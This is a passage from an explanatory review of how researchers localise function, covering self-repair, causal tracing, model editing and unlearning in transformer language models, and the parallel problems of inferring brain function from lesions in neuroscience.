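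Larger models still have backups. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the researchers held 34 responding heads at their normal outputs so they could not compensate, and the loss grew by 0.30 logits. That is much more than the net 0.07 in the table, perhaps because other heads changed in the opposite direction, though the researchers did not test this.

They counted two suppressing heads in each model, whatever its size. In large models, suppression by any further heads would therefore appear under "other heads", which affects the division between the columns but not the total loss. The evidence on scale comes mainly from one task. Rounding the weights of the name-copying heads to 4 bits gave a similar trend in the Pythia and OPT models. If the trend holds for other tasks, single ablations underestimate a component's importance less in large models than the research on GPT-2 small suggests.

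### Which layer gets the credit

Self-repair makes the apparent location of a function depend on the order in which an experimenter removes components. Suppose that in a 24-layer model, the layer 17 MLP retrieves an answer and adds 3 to its logit. A backup head in layer 20 normally adds 0.2, but adds 1.8 if the layer 17 MLP has written nothing. A head in layer 22 subtracts 1 only if the layer 17 MLP has written the answer.

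| Removed | Layer 17 | Layer 20 | Layer 22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.2 | −1 | 2.2 |
| Layer 17 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Layer 20 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2.0 |
| Layers 17 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intact model retrieves the answer in layer 17, and layers 20 and 22 compensate when layer 17 is removed. As a result, the layer whose removal does more damage depends on the order of removal. Removing layer 17 first lowers performance by 0.4, and then removing layer 20 lowers it by another 1.8, so the answer seems to come from layer 20. In the opposite order, removing layer 20 lowers performance by 0.2 and removing layer 17 lowers it by another 2.0, so the answer seems to come from layer 17.

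The experimenter can recover layer 17's contribution by removing it while holding layers 20 and 22 at their normal outputs. The total then falls from 2.2 to −0.8, a loss of 3. In the largest Pythia model, holding both the backups and the suppressing heads at their normal outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 1.02. The new loss was larger than the direct effect removed, so even this method does not always isolate a component's own contribution.

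The order of layers limits where compensation can happen, because a component can be affected only by components that run before it. Two of the eight backups in GPT-2 small, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as two of the name movers and in an earlier layer than the third, so their outputs cannot change when the name movers are removed. They may matter more afterwards, because of rescaling or because later heads respond differently, but they cannot take over by changing their outputs, as a head in layer 11 might.

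*The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether responsibility for an output belongs to the component that produces it in the intact network or to those that would compensate for its loss. For explaining a particular output, it belongs to the component that acted, but removing an ability from the model also requires disabling the backups. Neither answer necessarily identifies the layer that made the decision. For example, the name movers in layers 9 and 10 write "Mary", but heads in layer 8 and earlier rule out "John".

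## Where a fact is located and where it can be edited

Researchers can test a claim about location by removing a component (ablation) or by changing its weights so that the model gives a different answer from then on (model editing). If a certain layer retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing that layer's weights should be a good way to make the model answer "Paris". Researchers have used the location of a fact to choose which layer to edit, and have taken a successful edit as confirmation that they located the fact correctly.

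### Causal tracing

The best-known case is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which locates facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the experimenter saves every activation. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually destroys the right answer. For this prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the probability of "Seattle" as 92.3% without the noise and 0.1% with it. The third run keeps the noise but restores the saved activation at one token and one layer. The effect of that activation is

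effect = P(Seattle | noise, activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where restoring an activation brings the answer back.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 of those points, at layer 15. Restoring only the MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring late-layer activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the prediction comes directly from them.

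The peak alone does not show that layer 15 recalls the fact, since earlier layers may have already done so. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restoration while fixing the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked about as well as before. Fixing the attention outputs in the same way produced no such contrast. This is good evidence that the answer depends on what the MLPs between those layers compute.

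Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact equally well. If so, tracing can identify a range of layers worth editing, but a particular fact may have no best layer within that range.

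### Writing a new fact into a layer

To test their hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k is the average pattern of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle". The value v is a vector that, as the MLP's output at that token, makes the model answer "Paris". An optimiser searches for v. The new matrix is then

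W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and helps to limit the damage to other memories. Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v, so the MLP now returns the new value for this key. On 10,000 test facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, and 88.1% of the time when the question was rephrased.

*Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer* extends this to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers chosen by causal tracing. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, these are layers 4 to 9.

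However, an edit can make W′k = v for any matrix W, whatever W stored before. The edit therefore succeeds at any layer where the optimiser can find a v that later layers turn into the new answer, even if the edited layer never held the old fact.

### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one separately. Many of the effects peaked outside layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit as

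rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 90% scores 0.90.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. The tracing effect explained 1.6% by itself, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

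Much of the first percentage, the share explained by choice of layer, probably comes from edits failing at the last layer. That failure follows from the order of layers, because ROME writes its new value at the subject and there is no attention after the last layer to carry it to the end of the prompt. Nearly every edit worked in the other layers tested, where average scores were above 96%, so there was little variation for tracing to predict.

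Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, which resemble causal tracing more closely and mostly left more variation to explain:

| Problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Intact | Raise the probability of a false answer |
| Tracing reversal | Intact | Produce the answer the model gives under noise |
| Fact erasure | Intact | Lower the probability of the right answer |
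| Fact amplification | Intact | Raise the probability of the right answer |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Raise the probability of the right answer |

Hase and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers, with a limit on how far any single weight could move, on the four new problems. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in edit success on average, and adding the tracing results raised that share by at most 3.2 points. The largest increase, from 63.4% to 66.6%, was for fact forcing, which has the same input and goal as tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. The results for error injection also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations.

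### Why an edit can work somewhere else

In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing identifies which activations carry a fact while the model runs, whereas an editor needs to know which weights to change. They do not conclude that the method is wrong.

In the invented 24-layer model, an edit can successfully change the model's answer without changing the stored fact. The model completes "The capital of France is" by looking up "Paris" in the MLP of layer 17. Suppose an editor changes the MLP of layer 19 so that, for the same country and "capital city" marker, it adds a larger vector for "Lyon" than layer 17 adds for "Paris". The model now answers "Lyon", although layer 17 still looks up "Paris". Or suppose the editor instead changes layer 12 so that it turns "France" into "Italy" before layer 14 copies the country to the last position. The model then answers "Rome", because layer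 17 looks up Italy's capital.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because rearranging a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage. But the optimiser fits a vector to the layers that follow the edit, so each location can receive a different vector and the layers don't need to be interchangeable. Redundant copies of a fact could also weaken the link between tracing and editing, though they would tend to make edits fail.

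The negative result is also about individual facts, so tracing may still help to choose one layer for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts from five datasets at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. When they used the best single layer for a whole dataset, accuracy was usually within three percentage points of what they got by using the best layer for each fact. The good layers were similar across datasets but were in different parts of the three networks, so choosing a layer by relative depth would not have found them.

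Causal tracing chose layers better than chance in these experiments, but sometimes missed by a wide margin. On biographical texts, the traced layer of GPT-2 XL reached an accuracy of 69%, compared with 83% for the best fixed layer. Datta and colleagues propose choosing the layer L with the highest value of

Σ ∇_L loss(old answer) · ∇_L loss(new answer)

summed over a sample of facts. Each gradient is the direction in which changing that layer's weights would most increase the loss on an answer. The product is large when the weights strongly affect both answers in similar ways. On the biographical texts this reached 75%, and across editing methods and datasets its average advantage over tracing on a combined score was about 2%. A gradient describes what a change to the weights would do, which is closer to the editor's question than a restored activation is. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026)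 similarly reports that gradient-based methods are better at anticipating which components will matter after further training.

### The best edit at a random location

A comparison between locations is fair only if each gets an edit that suits it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how much this can matter, using attention heads and truthful answers instead of MLPs and facts. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads of Alpaca-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones. They then made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

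Wang and Veitch first repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. This is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it seems, because the added vectors came from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe also received a poor vector.

They then searched for the best edit at each location. Let r be the stream after a layer's attention part, o the combined outputs of its heads, and W the matrix that maps those outputs into the stream. The edited stream is

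r′ = r + (a · o) W b

Training adjusts a and b to make true answers more probable relative to false ones, up to a limit that discourages unnecessary changes. The vector b can be nonzero only for the chosen heads, so it controls what the edit writes and through which heads, while the product a · o controls how strongly the edit is applied.

With this method, editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but in many cases so did editing the 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them did as well as the full edit, and none of those five had an accurate probe. The selected heads kept only a slight advantage on a test of choosing between given answers, which measures the model's probabilities rather than the text it writes.

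These single-head edits are less local than they sound, because only b is restricted to one head. The edit can still read from all 32 heads in its layer through a, and what it reads determines how strongly it writes. The experiment shows that writing through any one of many heads can produce a truthful answer, but not that those heads can produce one unaided.

It is still enough to undermine the usual inference. A successful edit is weaker evidence that a location has a special role when edits often succeed at locations without one. If about a fifth of arbitrary heads pass the test, as here, passing it can multiply the odds that a head is special by at most 24/5, or about five. For sets of 16 heads, random choices often pass, so the factor is much closer to one and success is almost no evidence that a set is special.

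### Cases where the location helped

Some researchers have nevertheless obtained better edits by locating a mechanism first. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing tends to pick out the components that bring a fact into the output, so editing those components leaves the fact in place. They instead searched for the MLPs that look up the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on each layer of two Gemma models and a Llama model, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the MLPs that feed into the components that write the answer. They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts, keeping the number of trainable parameters the same for traced, lookup and random locations.

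Guo and colleagues found differences between the edits when they changed the test. After edits to individual athletes, only the models with edited lookup layers usually gave the new sport in a multiple-choice question too. They did so more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other locations. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits at traced locations, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models with traced edits, much as "Paris" remains in layer 17 when an editor changes layer 19.

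The advantage did not hold for every edit. For example, when Guo and colleagues replaced the sport of every basketball player, most locations did about equally well. On the more varied facts, the lookup edits again transferred best to multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing at any location, so the retraining results could not distinguish the locations.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports a similar contrast for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge instead of replacing it. Existing methods mostly suppressed the effect of the weight vectors that encode a concept and hardly changed the vectors themselves. Ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

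In all these studies, the researchers had to infer where the knowledge was. In two others, researchers planted it in known weights, and the results seem to disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, first trained all the weights of two models on facts about invented authors. They then taught the models more facts while updating only a random 10% of the vectors that the MLPs write. To remove the added facts, they trained either the same 10% or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retaining, training the same 10% had no significant advantage in either model (every p-value was above 0.3).

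In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, stored each group's details in its own random 5% of the eligible weights, then tried to remove three groups and keep the other three. When they used a simple method that changed only the weights storing the first three groups, the models forgot those groups' email addresses, kept a different kind of detail about the people in the other three, and lost only a moderate amount of general ability. The researchers then trained the models on other people's details and prompted them up to 200 times for each forgotten person. Models edited with the confined method leaked the fewest email addresses. For numerical details such as phone numbers, models edited with the best unconfined method resisted leaking equally well,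 and in one case models edited with a third method leaked nothing.

This evidence for the value of location is weaker than Lee and colleagues' evidence against it, because the confined method also used a different training objective from the methods it was compared with. Lee and colleagues changed only the region. But they did not test whether forgotten facts return after further training, and Boglioni and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, found much of the benefit in tests of this kind.

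The two studies also differed in where the model stored the knowledge it was meant to keep. Boglioni and colleagues stored it in separate weights, so an edit confined to the right region automatically spares it. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, it was spread over all the weights, including the target region, so confining the edit did not automatically protect it. Location may therefore help an editor mainly when a model stores different knowledge separately. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports this. With the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms, models whose representations overlapped less had a better balance between forgetting and retaining.

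### What an edit reveals about a layer

A fact is editable at a location if changing only the weights there is enough to change the model's answer. Editability depends on what those weights could be made to do, so a fact can be readable or causally relevant at a location without being editable there. Researchers have compared causal relevance with editability most directly, and the link is weak when causal relevance is measured by causal tracing. Evidence linking readability to editability is scarcer and mixed. Attention heads chosen for their high probe accuracy were no better to edit than random ones, but Guo and colleagues chose layers where probe accuracy rose rapidly, and their edits to those layers lasted.

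A successful edit at a layer shows that changing the layer's weights can produce the new answer on the tested prompts, and that later layers pass the change on. To show that the layer is a better place to edit than others, an experimenter has to make equally large edits at other layers, each optimised for its own layer, and find that they do worse.

A successful edit doesn't by itself show that the layer originally looked up the fact. If the old answer is still readable after the edit, or returns after a little retraining on other facts, the edit probably only overrode it. Even if neither happens, the edit may have acted before the lookup. In the invented model, changing "France" to "Italy" in layer 12 removes every trace of "Paris", but the model also answers "Italian" when asked for the language of France. An edit to the lookup itself should change the capital but not the language.

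An edit may fail only because the method is poor, as happened with the fixed vectors at random heads. If even the best edit fails, the later layers may be unable to use what the edited layer writes. ROME fails in the last layer of GPT-J for that reason, and it would fail there even if that layer stored the fact.

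## Inferring function from brain lesions

Neurologists inferred function from brain damage more than a century before anyone edited a language model, and they usually had to work with whatever damage illness or injury caused. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined Victor Leborgne, who could say little more than the syllable "tan". After Leborgne died, Broca found damage in the lower part of his left frontal lobe and concluded that speech depends on that area.

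This conclusion bore on an older dispute. Early in the century, Franz Joseph Gall had assigned mental faculties to separate parts of the brain, while opponents held that the brain works as a whole. *Network Neuroscience and the Adapted Mind* traces the later division between localisationism and holism to this dispute. Leborgne's brain supported localisation, but Boes and Thiebaut de Schotten (2022) note in *Brain disconnections refine the relationship between brain structure and function* that by 1874 Carl Wernicke was already explaining a loss of language comprehension by damage to a network of specialised areas.

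The most famous case of the twentieth century is Henry Molaison, long known as H.M. Surgeons treating his epilepsy removed parts of both temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus, and afterwards he could hardly form new memories. Brenda Milner and colleagues inferred that the hippocampus is crucial for forming them. *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* (Mah, Husain and colleagues, 2014) reports that other lesion studies have helped to locate perception, emotion, attention and decision-making.

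Brain imaging can show which regions become active during a task, but not whether they are necessary for it. Lesions can help to close this "causality gap", as Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) call it in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*. They also warn that a region can be necessary for an ability without being damaged in every patient who loses that ability. If losing the hippocampus always destroys the ability to form new memories, then the hippocampus is necessary for that ability, but some patients with amnesia have an undamaged hippocampus.

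Inferring a function from a deficit requires several assumptions. The first is that the lesion caused the deficit. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* that earlier small strokes or cognitive decline might have contributed. The relevant damage must also lie in the region under study, and the undamaged regions must still work as they did before. Generalising from a few patients requires the further assumption that the region does much the same job in other people.

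### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, damage to a brain region impairs task A but spares task B. The region may perform a process that only A requires, or A may just be harder. Suppose both tasks draw on the same resource, and A needs 80% of the normal supply while B needs 40%. Damage that leaves 60% will impair A and spare B, although no process is specific to A.

A double dissociation adds a second patient, in whom damage to region b impairs B and spares A. The single resource cannot explain this, because any damage that leaves too little for B also leaves too little for A. Neuropsychologists have therefore treated double dissociation as a gold standard, and often conclude that A and B are independent functions located in a and b.

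That conclusion goes too far. Suppose region a draws an animal's attention to the left and region b draws it to the right, each with a strength of 5. The animal notices objects on the left unless b is stronger than a by more than 2, and objects on the right unless a is stronger than b by more than 2.

| Damage | Strength of a | Strength of b | Notices left | Notices right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
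| Region a | 1 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Region b | 5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

An animal with damage to *a* ignores the left only because *b* is still strong, and it recovers when *b* is damaged too. So *a* is not a module for noticing things on the left, even though the two single lesions make a perfect double dissociation.

Similarly, in real brains, a second lesion can partly reverse the effect of a first. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, cite one such case, the Sprague effect. After damage to the visual cortex on one side, vision can partly return if the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, is damaged on the other side.

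In an earlier paper, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell reproduced such paradoxical effects in models of the orienting system and used them to explain why dissociations are unreliable. They addressed the general question of inferring function from lesions in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000). They simulated damage to a network of cortical and thalamic regions, tracked the loss of activity as it spread, and applied each standard form of inference to the results. Every form, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

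A simulation can prove that an inference is fallible, but it can't show how often the inference fails in patients unless the simulated spread of activity closely resembles the real one. Young and colleagues could still work out from lesion effects which structures in a simple orienting network contributed to which functions. Their method requires knowing how the structures connect, but that knowledge alone is not enough.

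*From Action to Cognition* defends dissociations on other grounds, arguing that they have mainly helped divide cognition into functional parts, not find where in the brain those parts are. Many neuropsychologists paid little attention to the exact site of a lesion, and a module in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's sense need not occupy one bounded area of the brain. This answers objections to the anatomical conclusion, but not all objections to the functional one, because in the orienting example both deficits come from a single comparison between a and b.

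### Effects at a distance

A lesion can also silence regions it does not touch. In the nineteenth century, Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard proposed that disease in one part of the brain could switch off distant parts, an idea he called "action at a distance" (*Brown-Séquard* gives the history). Constantin von Monakow later introduced the term diaschisis, from the Greek for "shocked throughout". *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* defines it as a loss of neuronal activity caused by the sudden loss of input from a damaged region.

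The reach of such effects seems to depend on where the damage is. In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) simulated a cortex of 998 small regions, with connections based on scans of five people. They removed 50 neighbouring regions at a time and counted the pairs of surviving regions whose activity became significantly more or less correlated. A lesion in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline, changed about 26,000 pairs, while a lesion of the same size in the visual cortex changed about 1,600. The model doesn't simulate behaviour, so it cannot show which abilities these changes would impair.

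Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) connected distant effects to behaviour in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. They studied the courtship song of zebra finches, which each bird learns when young and then repeats almost unchanged. A brain area called HVC is essential for the song and is thought to set its timing. HVC receives input from another area, Nif.

When the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, the birds did not sing for the first day, but on the second day their songs were much as before. The researchers temporarily silenced Nif in five other birds with the drug muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs were severely degraded and resembled the babbling of young finches or of adults without a working HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the degraded songs were probably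 not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

Taken alone, the drug experiment suggests that Nif helps produce the song, and the lesions suggest that it does not. To find out what happens soon after a lesion, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC activity fell immediately. Singing resumed after about 1.3 hours, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity had recovered by the third.

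The likely explanation is that HVC needs a certain amount of excitation to run. The researchers modelled it as a chain of neurons in which each group triggers the next. Without input from Nif, activity in the model travelled more slowly and often died out before the end of the chain. Activity recovered once each neuron adjusted its own excitability to restore its usual firing rate. After the lesion, real birds sang more slowly and broke off early, as the model predicted, although other mechanisms could have the same effect.

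Otchy and colleagues found a similar result in rats, which they trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had found that rats could still do this 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex. But injecting the drug muscimol into a much smaller part of the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill. One rat that went through both procedures performed badly under the lowest dose, then as well as ever ten days after a permanent lesion.

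Researchers often prefer temporary silencing because it gives the brain no time to compensate. A lesioned animal may do well because it has relearned the task with other circuits. Relearning does not explain these results, since the rats and the birds with lesions on both sides performed normally before they had practised. Otchy and colleagues propose calling an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or computation that the behaviour cannot get elsewhere. Nif appears to be permissive for a song the bird has already learned.

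However, recovery alone does not establish that an area is permissive. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) chronically silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that finches need for singing. The song was severely disrupted for about two months and then recovered, even though activity in the circuit had only partly returned to normal. The circuit was still necessary, but it could work without some of its neurons.

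### Redundancy

Lesions can also have too little effect. In the 1920s Karl Lashley removed different amounts of cortex from rats and tested them in mazes. Their errors depended mainly on how much cortex they had lost, and much less on which part. He called this mass action, and he used the term equipotentiality for the capacity of any intact part of an area to carry out the function of the whole.

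Specialised regions could also produce Lashley's results. A rat can learn a maze by sight, touch and smell, and a larger lesion is likely to impair more of these senses. Errors would then increase with the size of the lesion even if each region had its own function. The results are therefore good evidence against a single centre for learning mazes, but weaker evidence that cortical regions are alike.

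Degeneracy is the ability of different structures to produce the same behaviour, even when those structures are not alike. Eye movements are a well-studied example. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. According to *Methods matter*, a guide to interference techniques in animals, permanent loss of either structure causes only temporary problems with these movements, but loss of both causes lasting problems.

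This kind of backup is hard to detect in patients. Suppose an ability needs only one of two regions, X or Y, and strokes damage each region independently in 10% of patients. In a sample of 200, about 20 will have damage to X, but only about two of those will also have damage to Y and show a deficit, so X will look almost irrelevant. If the ability instead requires both regions, 19% of patients will have the deficit, but nearly half of them will have an intact X. Seghier and Price (2023), in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, list both situations among the reasons why studies of patient groups miss real relationships.

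People may also use different brain structures for the same task. Genon and colleagues give the example of remembering that two items belong together. A person can store the pair as a single unit or as two linked items, and the second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus. The same lesion could therefore impair one person's performance but not another's, even if both performed equally well before it.

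In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) showed redundancy directly in mice. They studied the activity that builds up in the premotor cortex while a mouse waits to make a movement it has already chosen. When they briefly silenced one hemisphere with light, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but the pattern did not return when they silenced both hemispheres. The intact hemisphere must therefore have supplied the information that restored the other.

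Li and colleagues also cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain the preparatory activity on its own. By combining the three interventions, they worked out that the premotor cortex has two modules, each able to hold the plan and to restore it in the other. Silencing only one side might have suggested that the premotor cortex is not needed for planning.

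### Damage that follows the blood vessels

Experimenters can choose where to place a lesion in an animal, but where a stroke causes damage depends on the blood vessels. Neighbouring regions that share an artery tend to be damaged together, even if they have different functions. This can shift the apparent location of a function, because the usual method of lesion mapping tests each voxel (a small cube of the brain scan) separately to see whether damage there is more common in patients with the deficit than in patients without it.

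Suppose damage to any quarter of area A causes a deficit, and area B is not involved. Among 100 patients with the deficit, each quarter of A is damaged in 25, and B is damaged in all 100 because the same artery supplies both areas. Among 100 patients without the deficit, none has damage to A and 10 have damage to B. The method will find a much stronger association with B, because the rate of damage differs between the groups by 90 percentage points for B but only 25 for each quarter of A.

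Mah and colleagues estimated the likely size of this error using brain scans from 581 stroke patients, mirrored onto one hemisphere. They invented functions with known locations, because the true location of most functions is unknown. For each of 90,469 voxels, they assumed that damage to that voxel alone caused a deficit, labelled patients according to whether their lesion included it, and ran the standard analysis. On average, the centre of the region it identified was 15.7 mm from the true voxel, enough to place a function in the wrong area or even the wrong lobe. The errors tended to follow the branches of the arteries, and many cortical locations shifted into the white matter beneath.

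The region always included the true voxel in these simulations, so part of the error comes from reducing a large region to its centre. But the error was about as large when the researchers used more realistic functions, which depended on whole cortical areas and failed 90% of the time when at least a fifth of the area was damaged. The mean displacement was 15.9 mm from the centre of the identified region and 15.2 mm from its most significant voxel.

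Patients with spatial neglect ignore one side of space. Some evidence links the disorder to two separate areas, one frontal and one parietal, while another lesion study placed it in the superior temporal gyrus. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that followed damage to either of the two areas, and the standard analysis located it mainly in the superior temporal gyrus. The same error could explain the conflicting findings if neglect depends on the frontal and parietal areas, but the simulation does not show that it does.

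Larger samples do not reduce the error, because it is systematic, and a second study of stroke patients will tend to repeat it. Mah and colleagues argue that real studies must be less accurate than their simulations, because errors in modelling the deficit add to errors from the pattern of damage. But errors in different directions can partly cancel, so 15.7 mm is better understood as a typical error under their assumptions than as a minimum.

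### Mapping many regions at once

One solution is to analyse all the voxels together. Mah and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the simulated deficit from the whole pattern of damage, which gave each voxel a weight. For the two areas in the neglect example, the classifier correctly identified 80% of the affected patients and 97% of the unaffected ones, and the largest weights were in those areas. In the example of A and B, such a classifier could learn from the ten patients with damage to B alone that this damage does not cause the deficit. Without such patients, no statistical method could separate the effects of the two areas. The approach also needs hundreds or thousands of patients, and it may not work for more than two areas.

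A second approach borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a coalition among its members. Let v(S) be performance when only the regions in S are intact. The value of region i is

γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [ v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R)) ]

where the sum runs over all n! orders R in which the n regions could be added, and Sᵢ(R) contains the regions that come before i. It is the average improvement from adding region i. If either of two regions is enough for perfect performance, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each gets a value of ½. Single lesions would have given both of them 0.

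If the task requires both regions, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, and each again gets ½. The values alone therefore cannot show whether either region is enough or both are needed. To distinguish these cases, the method also has to calculate how one region's contribution depends on the other.

Zavaglia and colleagues applied the method to 148 stroke patients, dividing each hemisphere into eight regions. These can be intact or damaged in 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but there were at most 77 patients per hemisphere, so a machine-learning model had to predict performance for most combinations. A linear model gave the best results. This limits the analysis, because a purely linear model assumes that damage to one region has the same effect whichever other regions are damaged. Performance was a single score for stroke severity that combined language, movement, vision and other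 abilities, so it is unsuitable for locating any one of them.

### Mapping connections

Other researchers map the connections that a lesion cuts. In *Brain disconnections link structural connectivity with function and behaviour*, Thiebaut de Schotten, Foulon and Nachev (2020) overlaid the lesions of 1,333 stroke patients on white matter maps from 163 healthy people and estimated which regions each lesion would disconnect. They reduced the results to 46 typical patterns, 40 of which significantly matched the regions active during particular tasks in imaging studies. The disconnections matched this activity better than the lesions themselves did.

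Disconnections from real strokes matched brain activity better than those from artificial lesions of the same sizes placed at random. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues suggest that strokes have shaped psychology's list of functions, because abilities that patients often lose together came to count as one function, and researchers then designed imaging tasks around these functions. But arteries and functional systems might also line up for developmental reasons. The study compared disconnections with activity in healthy people, not with the patients' own deficits.

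Lesion network mapping uses correlations in activity instead of fibres. It starts from lesions in different places that cause the same symptom. For each lesion, researchers look up which regions' activity correlates with activity at that site in healthy people, then search for regions that recur across the lesions. Joutsa and colleagues describe eleven lesions in different places that had each relieved a patient's tremor. All belonged to one circuit, whose hub was the part of the thalamus that surgeons already target to treat tremor.

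Lesion network mapping is now in dispute. *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* (van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the networks the method has produced look highly similar, although they supposedly underlie conditions as different as addiction, depression, psychosis and epilepsy. One explanation is that the method mostly detects hubs, the regions that correlate with many others. If the lesions are widely scattered, averaging their connectivity maps gives something close to the average map of the whole brain, which is strongest at the hubs whatever the symptom.

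Defenders reply that critics overstate the similarity and that networks specific to a symptom do exist. A good control is to compare lesions that cause an effect with lesions that do not, because subtracting one average map from the other removes much of what they share. Some studies have done this. Joutsa and colleagues describe one that compared lesions in smokers who then lost their addiction with lesions in smokers who kept smoking. A network that has not passed such a test is weak evidence about its symptom. The question has practical consequences because some treatments based on the method are already in clinical trials, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

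In the most recent models, a deficit need not have one location. *Beyond one-to-one mappings* (Nave, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 252 patients who had surgery for slow-growing brain tumours and took up to 19 cognitive tests the day before the operation and again three months later. Comparing the results helps to separate the effect of the surgery from earlier problems. For each hemisphere, the researchers built a network with one layer for the tests, one for severed fibre tracts and one for removed cortex, and linked items that tended to vary together. Some tests were associated mainly with one tract, while others, such as verbal fluency, were associated with several. Some tracts and cortical regions were also associated with many tests.

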